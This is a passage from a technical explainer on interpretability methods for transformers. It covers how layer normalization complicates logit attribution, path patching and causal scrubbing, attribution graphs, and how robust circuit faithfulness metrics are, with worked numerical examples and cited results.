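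Studies that measured the gap between two answers found smaller shares, as the example suggests. In the six Pythia models tested on the name task, normalization restored 1% to 15% of the direct effect removed. In the true-or-false tests by Ahmad and colleagues, rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked.

Gong and colleagues also repeated their test of the backup name movers with all the normalization factors frozen. The backups kept about 80% of their increase in importance, so most of their response is real compensation. Freezing the factors also stopped other heads from seeming to gain importance, which made the backups easier to identify and raised the score from 0.941 to 0.983.

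### Is it safe to freeze the factor?

Direct logit attribution freezes only the final factor. A full expansion into paths also needs a frozen factor for every block, for a total of 65 at each token position in a 64-block model. Freezing the factors doesn't change the output on the original input, but the resulting scores may not predict what would happen if a component were missing.

Heimersheim defends the practice on two grounds. The stream's size varies little between prompts, except at the first token and at end-of-text tokens. GPT-2 can also learn to work with a constant factor, which suggests that the varying factor does nothing important.

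Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested how much freezing σ matters for every attention head in GPT-2 small. They compared each head's direct logit attribution with the change they got by subtracting the head's output from the final stream and recomputing σ. On 1,000 text sequences, the two differed on average by 49% of the average size of the recomputed effect (95% confidence interval: 30% to 66%).

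This is a large error, but it doesn't affect all heads equally. By the formula above, the difference between the two measures is

(S/S′ − 1) × (logit − direct effect)

With a ratio of 1.02 and a logit of 15, this error is 0.29 for a head with a direct effect of 0.5 and 0.30 for a head with none. Freezing therefore estimates the effects of the most important heads fairly well, but does poorly for heads that write little towards the token. The test also used the logit of a single token and removed heads completely, which changes σ the most. If the example instead measured the token's lead over a rival, and that lead were 2, the error would be only 0.03. Chlenski and colleagues likewise found that the indirect term was small when they deleted sentences from prompts and measured the gap between two answers, although deleting a sentence is quite different from deleting a head.

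Letting the factor change with the stream creates a different problem for gradient scores. Doubling the whole stream doesn't change the normalized vector. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall, 2026) proves that the gradient therefore has no component along the stream. So if we score each component by multiplying its output by the gradient, the scores add up to zero, however high the logit is. In the example with A and B, the gradient scores are 0.54 and −0.54, while the frozen scores are 0.85 and 0, which add up to the logit.

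The clearest evidence against freezing the scale comes from a small group of "confidence neurons" in the last MLP layer. The unembedding maps what they write to nearly zero, so they have almost no direct effect on the logits. But they lengthen the stream, so layer normalization shrinks all the logits and the model becomes less confident. Suppose the stream has a length of 4 and such a neuron adds a vector of length 3 at right angles to it. The length becomes 5, and a lead of 4 logits shrinks to 3.2. With only two possible tokens, the top one's probability falls from 98.2% to 96.1%.

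Baroni and colleagues mean-ablated three of these neurons in GPT-2 medium, and the loss rose. In a version of the model without layer normalization, ablating them had no effect. The neurons therefore affect the loss only through the layer normalization scale, which direct logit attribution holds fixed.

### Models without layer normalization

Heimersheim made the first such version of GPT-2 small by replacing σ with its average over a few prompts. Replacing σ everywhere at once broke the model beyond repair. The loss stayed far above 20, whereas guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give 10.8. Heimersheim then replaced the normalization steps gradually, training the model between replacements on about 500 million tokens in total. The final loss was 3.000, compared with 2.966 for a copy that had the same extra training but kept its normalization.

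The first attempt's failure is not evidence against freezing σ in attribution, because attribution uses the actual σ for each input and position, not an average. The second attempt involved extra training that altered the weights, so its success doesn't show that the original GPT-2 makes no use of a changing σ.

Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2. They obtained these losses on web text after equal amounts of extra training:

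| Model | With layer normalization | Without | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| GPT-2 medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| GPT-2 large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

In GPT-2 small, removing normalization eliminated the 49% gap between direct logit attribution and the recomputed effect, as it must when σ is constant. But attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an activation, was about as inaccurate as before on 480 name-task prompts. Most of its error must come from other nonlinear steps, such as the softmax and the MLP layers.

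Baroni and colleagues didn't measure self-repair in these models. With a constant factor, S/S′ is always 1, so normalization can't contribute to self-repair. Other heads and MLP layers could still compensate, and the extra training may have changed how much they compensate. The frozen-factor test by Gong and colleagues is the nearest substitute, since it doesn't change the weights.

The models without normalization were also overconfident. The GPT-2 XL version had an average loss of 130 on one broad collection of texts, because it gave almost no probability to certain rare tokens in three of 10,000 samples. Kanavalau and colleagues suggest that the overconfidence arises because, without the final normalization, training can reduce the loss on tokens the model already predicts correctly just by making the stream longer, which increases all the logits. They therefore removed the normalization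 inside GPT-2 small but kept the final normalization, and reached a loss of 3.058. A path expansion of that model needs only one frozen factor per position.

The largest of these models has 1.5 billion parameters. The team's forum post, also titled *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, mentions an attempt on Pythia models that they didn't have time to finish. The conference version has a more cautious title, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. When Baroni and colleagues presented it in April 2026, they still left whether the method works beyond GPT-2 XL to follow-up work.

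Another approach is to train models with a different function in place of normalization. In *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) searched for functions that act on each entry separately, building on an earlier design that used the S-shaped function tanh. These functions have no shared divisor, but they are nonlinear, so the final sum no longer splits exactly among components. For example, tanh(1 + 1) is 0.96, but tanh(1) + tanh(1) is 1.52.

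### When a few huge values set the scale

A few entries of the residual stream grow far larger than the rest at some token positions, most often the first. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces these massive activations to the RMSNorm and MLP weights of one layer.

Suppose one entry of a 1,000-entry stream is 1,000 and all the others are about 1. Then σ is about 32, and after the division the ordinary entries are about 0.03. A later block's input at that position is almost entirely the huge entry. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes the result as a sparse, nearly constant vector, which helps heads use the position as a place to attend when they have nothing to copy. If we removed the component that wrote the huge entry, the other entries the block reads there would become about 32 times larger.

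Gradients shrink at these positions too. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) proves that the largest gradient RMSNorm can pass back is inversely proportional to the magnitude of the residual stream. A component can therefore have a tiny gradient score even if removing it completely would change the output a great deal.

This problem affects paths through the middle blocks but largely spares direct logit attribution, because the huge values appear in the middle layers and shrink again before the final normalization. In GPT-2 medium, Baroni and colleagues found that the length of the residual stream at the first token jumped from about 500 to 3,600 at one layer. Without layer normalization, it stayed between about 300 and 500. Even so, the share of heads that gave at least 30% of their attention to the first token fell only from 55% to 45%, so the huge values can't be the only reason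 heads attend there.

### Normalization before, after or around a block

The component sum depends on where the normalization goes. Writing N for the normalization step, the three main arrangements are

- **before the block (pre-norm):** x + f(N(x))
- **after the addition (post-norm):** N(x + f(x))
- **around the block (Peri-LN):** x + N(f(N(x)))

The formulas in earlier sections assume pre-norm, which Kanavalau and colleagues describe as more stable in training than the original post-norm design. In a pre-norm model, the final normalization divides early and late outputs by the same number. But the stream usually gets longer as blocks add to it, so a late block has to add a longer vector to turn the stream by the same angle. Suppose the embedding and every output have length 1 and are all at right angles. The stream then has length 2 after three additions to the embedding, and the next output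 turns it by about 27 degrees. After 63 additions it has length 8, and the next output turns it by about 7 degrees. This is one reason a late layer can be easy to delete even when it isn't redundant.

In a post-norm model, each normalization also divides everything that earlier blocks wrote. If we freeze the normalization factors, the final stream is still a sum over components, with each output divided by every factor that comes after it. If each block's output is as large as its input and at right angles to it, each division shrinks the earlier contributions by √2. After 24 blocks, the embedding has shrunk by a factor of 4,096, while the last block's output has shrunk only by √2. Real blocks may write smaller outputs, but the design still gives late layers more weight unless the early ones write in directions that later blocks reinforce.

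With normalization around the block, the component sum is exact again if we count each block's normalized output as its contribution. Normalizing the output controls how much each block can add, and Kanavalau and colleagues describe the design as balancing the growth of the stream against the flow of gradients. But it also makes single heads harder to score, because the heads in an attention block now share a divisor before their outputs reach the stream. Removing one head therefore rescales the others in the same layer. To give each head its own direct effect, we have to freeze that divisor as well as the final one.

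## Do path scores predict the results of interventions?

A path score implies that changing what travels along the path should change the output by a matching amount. This prediction is a valid test of the score under all three views. The separate-paths view also requires the predictions to hold when we change several paths at once.

### Path patching on three components

Take three components, A, B and C, in that order. B copies whatever A writes. C adds up what A and B wrote and writes the amount by which the total exceeds 3, or 0 if it doesn't. The output is the sum of what all three write. We run the model on two prompts:

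| | A writes | B writes | C writes | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Second prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An edge is the connection through which one component receives another's output. To patch the edge from A to C:

1. Run both prompts and store what each component writes.
2. Go back to the first prompt and recompute C, giving it A's value from the second prompt (0) and B's value from the first (2). The total is now 2, so C writes 0.
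3. Add C's new value to the original outputs of A and B.
4. Read the output, which is 2 + 2 + 0 = 4. Patching the edge lowered it by 1.

To test the path from A through B to C, we also recompute B from A's second value and pass the result only to C, while the final sum keeps B's original output. The edge from B to C, by contrast, carries B's entire output, including any part that depends on inputs other than A.

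| Path patched | Fall in output |
|---|---|
| A → output | 2 |
| A → B → output | 2 |
| A → C → output | 1 |
| A → B → C → output | 1 |
| All four together | 5 |

The four separate falls add up to 6 because C stops writing when it loses either input. Each score is correct for its own intervention, but their sum gives the wrong prediction for all four interventions together.

Every patch needs its own run, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov describe the standard method, edge attribution patching, in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024). It multiplies the change in what an edge carries by the gradient, and scores all edges with two forward passes and one backward pass. On the first prompt, C's slope is 1, so the estimate for the edge from A to C is 2 × 1 = 2, twice the true effect.

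EAP-IG, an improved version of EAP, averages the gradient over points between the two prompts. If A's output falls steadily from 2 to 0, C's slope is 1 for the first quarter of the way and 0 after that, for an average of 0.25. The edges from A and B to C then score 0.5 each. These scores add up to the true joint effect of 1, but each is only half the effect of intervening on its edge alone. No pair of scores could match both the single and the joint interventions in this example.

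### Giving each branch its own prompt

Causal scrubbing starts from the unraveled tree. For the three components, the tree is

A(x₁) + B(A(x₂)) + C(A(x₃) + B(A(x₄)))

with a separate copy of the prompt for each path. Suppose we think that C doesn't use what reaches it through B, and that A's direct contribution depends only on whether the prompt contains a number. We then replace x₄ with a random prompt, and x₁ with a random prompt that matches the original on whether it contains a number. The other two copies stay as they were. We run the tree with many such draws and check whether performance holds up.

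C still adds its two inputs before applying its threshold, so the test doesn't require C's response to a sum to equal the sum of its responses to each input. The hypothesis about C is false in this example, and the test detects the error whenever A writes 0 on prompt x₄, because C's output then falls from 1 to 0.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe path patching as a simpler special case, in which one alternative prompt supplies every path that the hypothesis leaves out.

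### A test of whole paths in a small model

The standard account of induction heads is that a first-layer head marks where the induction head should copy from. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used path patching to test this account in a two-layer, attention-only model with eight heads per layer. They left the input to the paths in the account unchanged, replaced the input to the other paths through two induction heads with text from elsewhere, and measured the average absolute change in loss per token on 100,000 web documents. A hypothesis explains 0% if it does no better than treating every path through the two heads as unimportant, and 100% if the loss on every token stays the same.

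| Paths kept | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| The standard account | 28.2% |
| Also paths through first-layer heads that read from their own position | 48.6% |
| Also paths from the last few tokens, for matching longer phrases | 55.2% |
| Also paths that let one head repeat earlier tokens without a match | 73.5% |

The paths that researchers considered the essence of the mechanism therefore explained less than a third of what the heads did. The researchers made the last addition after looking at individual tokens where the patched model did worse, which suggested that one of the heads also tended to repeat words in general.

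In the same experiment, the separate scores predicted the joint intervention poorly. Restricting only the content the heads copy left 36% unexplained, compared with 51% for only their queries and 47% for only their keys. These figures add up to 134%, but restricting all three together left 72%. This doesn't prove that the paths interact, because separate absolute changes can add up to more than the joint change even when the underlying effects simply add and partly cancel.

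### How attribution graphs score connections

Anthropic's attribution graphs cover far more connections than anyone could patch one by one. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build a graph for a single prompt as follows:

1. Train a substitute for the MLP layers, made of millions of features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Few are active at once, with an average of 88 per token in an 18-layer research model and 235 in Claude 3.5 Haiku.
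2. Run the original model on the prompt and freeze its attention patterns and normalization factors, so that the graph leaves out any effects that work through them.
3. Add an error term wherever the features fail to reproduce an MLP output. The graph's outputs then match the model's exactly on this prompt.
4. Score each edge by multiplying the source feature's activation by the strength of its connection to the target. The edges into a feature add up to its total input, before the threshold that decides whether it is active.
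5. Add up each feature's influence on the output over routes of every length.

The error terms matter, because without them the substitute chose the same next token as the research model on only 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tested only prompts that the research model got right with less than 80% confidence.

Even a single edge in the graph is a sum, since it combines every route between two features through attention heads and skip connections. To add up routes with several steps, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they total 1. If M is the resulting matrix, influence over all routes is

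M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix and Mᵏ covers the routes with k steps.

Suppose feature F adds 3 to a logit and feature G subtracts 1. Half of G's input comes from F and half from an error term. By absolute value, the edges from F and G into the logit have shares of 0.75 and 0.25, so F's influence is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. The other 0.125 belongs to the error term. But F's route through G lowers the logit by 0.5, so F's net contribution is 2.5, less than its direct contribution of 3. Influence ignores signs, so it adds the two routes and measures how much passes through F rather than F's net effect on the logit.

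An error term has no inputs, so a path can't be traced back past one. In one representative graph, 61% of the influence on the output led back to the prompt's tokens. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request written in scrambled capital letters, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, and the graph couldn't show what led the model to refuse.

The routes in these graphs average only 2.3 steps in the research model, but that isn't evidence that the model's own paths are short, because route length depends on how the features are defined. The average rose to 3.7 when Ameisen and colleagues gave each MLP layer its own set of features. On one prompt about Copenhagen, a chain of seven similar features became a single step once features could write to many layers.

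### Where interventions agreed with the graphs

On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graph and compared the change in the model's output with several scores. A feature's influence over all routes predicted the change better than its direct edges to the output, which predicted it better than the feature's activation. Including the longer routes therefore improved the predictions, even with attention frozen.

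They also ablated each feature and measured the change in the features after it. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the graph's influence scores. Few pairs of features had high influence and no measured effect, or the reverse.

Both tests kept the attention patterns frozen during the interventions, as they were in the graph, which makes agreement easier than it would be in normal use. Ameisen and colleagues also point out that direct edges are "nearly forced to be confirmed" in this setting, because the intervention changes the same fixed connection that the edge describes. The tests therefore really only check the effects further along a route.

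The graphs predict those effects worst. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the frozen graph model and in the original, the resulting changes one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew considerably over further layers, and the sizes of the changes diverged more than their directions. The researchers suspect that the frozen normalization factors cause much of the error in size.

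Individual case studies gave a similar mix of success and failure. For 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to compute the last digit and the approximate size of the sum along separate paths. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit did not change, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

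Most case studies changed whole groups of features and checked only the direction of the effect. They usually tried the intervention at several layers and kept the one with the largest effect. Changing the answer often required pushing features to negative values, because setting them to zero wasn't enough. These experiments are good evidence that the features are involved in the answer, but weak evidence that the sizes of the edges are accurate.

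### How faithful are the circuits?

A circuit keeps the highest-scoring components or edges and ablates the rest. Its faithfulness is the share of the model's behaviour that remains:

faithfulness = (circuit's output − output with everything ablated) / (full model's output − output with everything ablated)

Faithfulness is a looser test than predicting each intervention, since a circuit can be faithful even if the scores inside it are wrong. Hanna and colleagues warn that sharing many edges with a known circuit doesn't guarantee faithfulness. They found that EAP-IG produced more faithful circuits than the plain gradient estimate.

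Mueller, Geiger and colleagues compared circuit-finding methods on the same tasks and models in *MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Attribution methods and mask optimization, which learns which parts of the network to keep, did best. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), Nikankin, Arad and colleagues then improved on earlier results for several of the benchmark's tasks and models by selecting edges differently. They favoured edges with strong positive scores that stayed consistent across resamples of the data, and they chose the whole set at once instead of adding edges greedily. Some of the earlier error must therefore have come from assembling the circuit rather than from the scoring method.

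*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) compares choosing a circuit's features by their total effect on everything later with choosing them by their edges to later features already in the circuit. On 1,500 ImageNet images, choosing by edges raised faithfulness from 64.9% to 74.2% in a standard vision transformer, but only from 50.7% to 52.2% in CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. Correcting noisy gradients helped much more, raising faithfulness to 94.1% and 82.3%, respectively.

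The same experiments tested the links inside the circuit by ablating features and measuring how much the activation of later features in the circuit fell. The average drop was 54.5% in the standard transformer's circuit, compared with 35.6% in a randomly chosen circuit. For faithfulness, the figures were 94.1% and 30.2%. Reproducing the model's output is evidently easier than identifying which features affect which others.

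Faithfulness also depends on what replaces the ablated parts. In the three-component example, suppose a circuit leaves out both edges into C. If the replacements come from the second prompt, the circuit's output is 4 and its faithfulness is (4 − 0)/(5 − 0) = 80%. If they come from a third prompt on which A and B each write 1, the circuit's output is still 4, but ablating everything now gives an output of 2, so faithfulness falls to (4 − 2)/(5 − 2) = 67%.

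In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), Miller, Chughtai and Saunders examined three published circuits, including the one for completing "Mary and John", and found that small, reasonable-looking changes to the ablation method often changed the faithfulness score significantly. A faithfulness percentage therefore means little unless we know how the researchers ablated the rest of the model.

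### Are circuits consistent and specific to a task?

Even a faithful circuit may not describe how a model performs one particular task. Li and Subramani extracted circuits from five models for six tasks, using 1,000 examples per task. They used EAP-IG and relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a signal designed to preserve total credit from layer to layer. They kept the top 10% of units for each example, then built each task's circuit from the units kept in at least half of its examples.

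| | Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and MLP blocks, relevance patching | MLP neurons, EAP-IG | MLP neurons, relevance patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost from ablating a task's own circuit instead of another task's (percentage points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits made of heads and MLP blocks were consistent but barely specific to their tasks, while circuits made of neurons were specific but changed from one example to the next. Many heads and MLP blocks seem to be needed for every task. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six EAP-IG circuits shared 17 components, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. In Gemma 2 2B, circuits made of learned features were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

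Switching between the two scoring methods also changed the circuit more than switching tasks did. The two methods' circuits for the same task shared only 23% of their combined heads and MLP blocks, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%.

The disagreement between the two methods' circuits for the same task is a serious problem for the separate-paths view. If each component had one correct score and both methods estimated it well, the circuits should be very similar. Under the redundancy view, we would expect them to differ where components can replace one another. But poor gradient estimates could also cause the disagreement, and this comparison can't distinguish between the two explanations.

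### When later components erase what earlier ones wrote

Direct logit attribution can give a large score to information that never reaches the output. Suppose an early head writes a temporary signal for a middle layer, and the signal happens to be one that would add 3 to the "Paris" logit if it reached the output. If a later head erases the signal by writing the opposite vector, the early head still gets a score of 3 for "Paris", and the later head gets −3.

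If we remove the early head, the later head has nothing to clear, and the logit stays the same apart from anything the middle layer did with the signal. The later head's score of −3 comes from clearing the early head's signal, but someone reading only the scores would conclude that one head promotes "Paris" and the other independently suppresses it.

Path patching reveals the mistake, because removing the signal from the direct path to the output lowers the logit by 3, while removing it from the path through the later head raises the logit by 3. Direct logit attribution measures only what each component wrote, so it doesn't show that the later head's contribution depends on the signal.

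The erasure neurons that Rushing and Nanda found in language models partly do this. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, note that this makes direct logit attribution harder to interpret for early layers, which have more layers after them.

Their own method traces a token's logit backwards through a frozen model, so each score covers all the routes from a word or component. They tested it on prompt words in Llama 3.1 8B by comparing how likely the right answer was when they kept only the highest-scoring words and when they removed only those words. On factual prompts the gap was 28.1 points, compared with 19.6 for the best of the other methods they tested. On questions about a passage the gap was 74.8 points, slightly more than the 72.4 for averaging the model's attention to each word.

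These scores don't add up exactly to the logit, because Jantsch and colleagues gave up that property to get more stable results through the softmax. Scores can therefore predict the results of interventions well even when they don't divide the output exactly.

### Components, edges and whole paths

Component scores are the easiest to check, because we can remove one component and recompute the rest. But removing it also removes every path through it. Edge scores make more precise predictions. Chen, Plaat and van Stein tested some of them by cutting a component off from all later MLP layers in Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The average rank correlation between their scores and the resulting damage was 0.86 to 0.96. This supports the scores for a component's combined influence on later MLP layers, but not the scores for individual connections.

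Nobody seems to have tested scores for individual complete paths at scale. The induction experiment tested groups of complete paths, but in a model with only 16 heads. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also used path patching on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, but they patched all the paths through a head at once.

In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) come closer to a large test of ranked paths. They traced how image models such as CLIP recognise abstract concepts in icons, for example "angry" from a picture of fire. They ranked complete paths by the total strength of their edges and added noise to features on the strongest ones. At one noise level, disturbing features that carried half of the total flow cut the probability of the right concept to about a seventh. Adding the same noise to random features had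 an effect several orders of magnitude smaller.

This is good evidence that the ranking identifies important features. But noise in a feature disturbs every path through it, including low-ranked ones, so the experiment doesn't show that the path scores are correct.

Much of the difficulty comes from the number of paths. Chen, Plaat and van Stein can compute a token's total credit over all paths exactly, but they have to drop paths with little credit when they list them individually. They warn that this can miss weak paths in deeper models. Many weak paths could still matter together, and patching a few of the strongest would not reveal their combined effect.

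### Using scores to choose what to test

One reply to these problems is that scores don't have to be exact if researchers use them only to decide which interventions to run. A group of interpretability researchers argues this in an overview on Neuronpedia. They write that existing tools, "while imperfect, are sufficient to answer many important questions", and cite the mechanisms that researchers found in Claude 3.5 Haiku using attribution graphs and follow-up interventions.

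An attribution graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, and patching each one would take a separate run. If a score that takes little compute ranks most of the important edges near the top, a researcher can patch a few hundred and discard those that fail the test. The graph for 36 + 59 was useful in this way because it showed possible separate routes for the last digit and the size of the sum, which interventions largely confirmed.

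Testing only the highest-scoring candidates can't find what the scores missed. A dormant backup head may have a score of zero, and so may a head whose only role is to steer another head's attention. Attribution graphs have a similar gap because they normally show only active features. For example, Ameisen and colleagues describe features that promote declining to answer. Known names suppress these features, so explaining a confident wrong answer may require finding out why one of them stayed inactive. They found these features by comparing prompts about known and unknown people.

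Researchers can estimate how much a score misses by also patching a random sample of low-scoring edges. If patching them has little effect, even in groups, the shortlist is probably adequate for that behaviour and kind of prompt.
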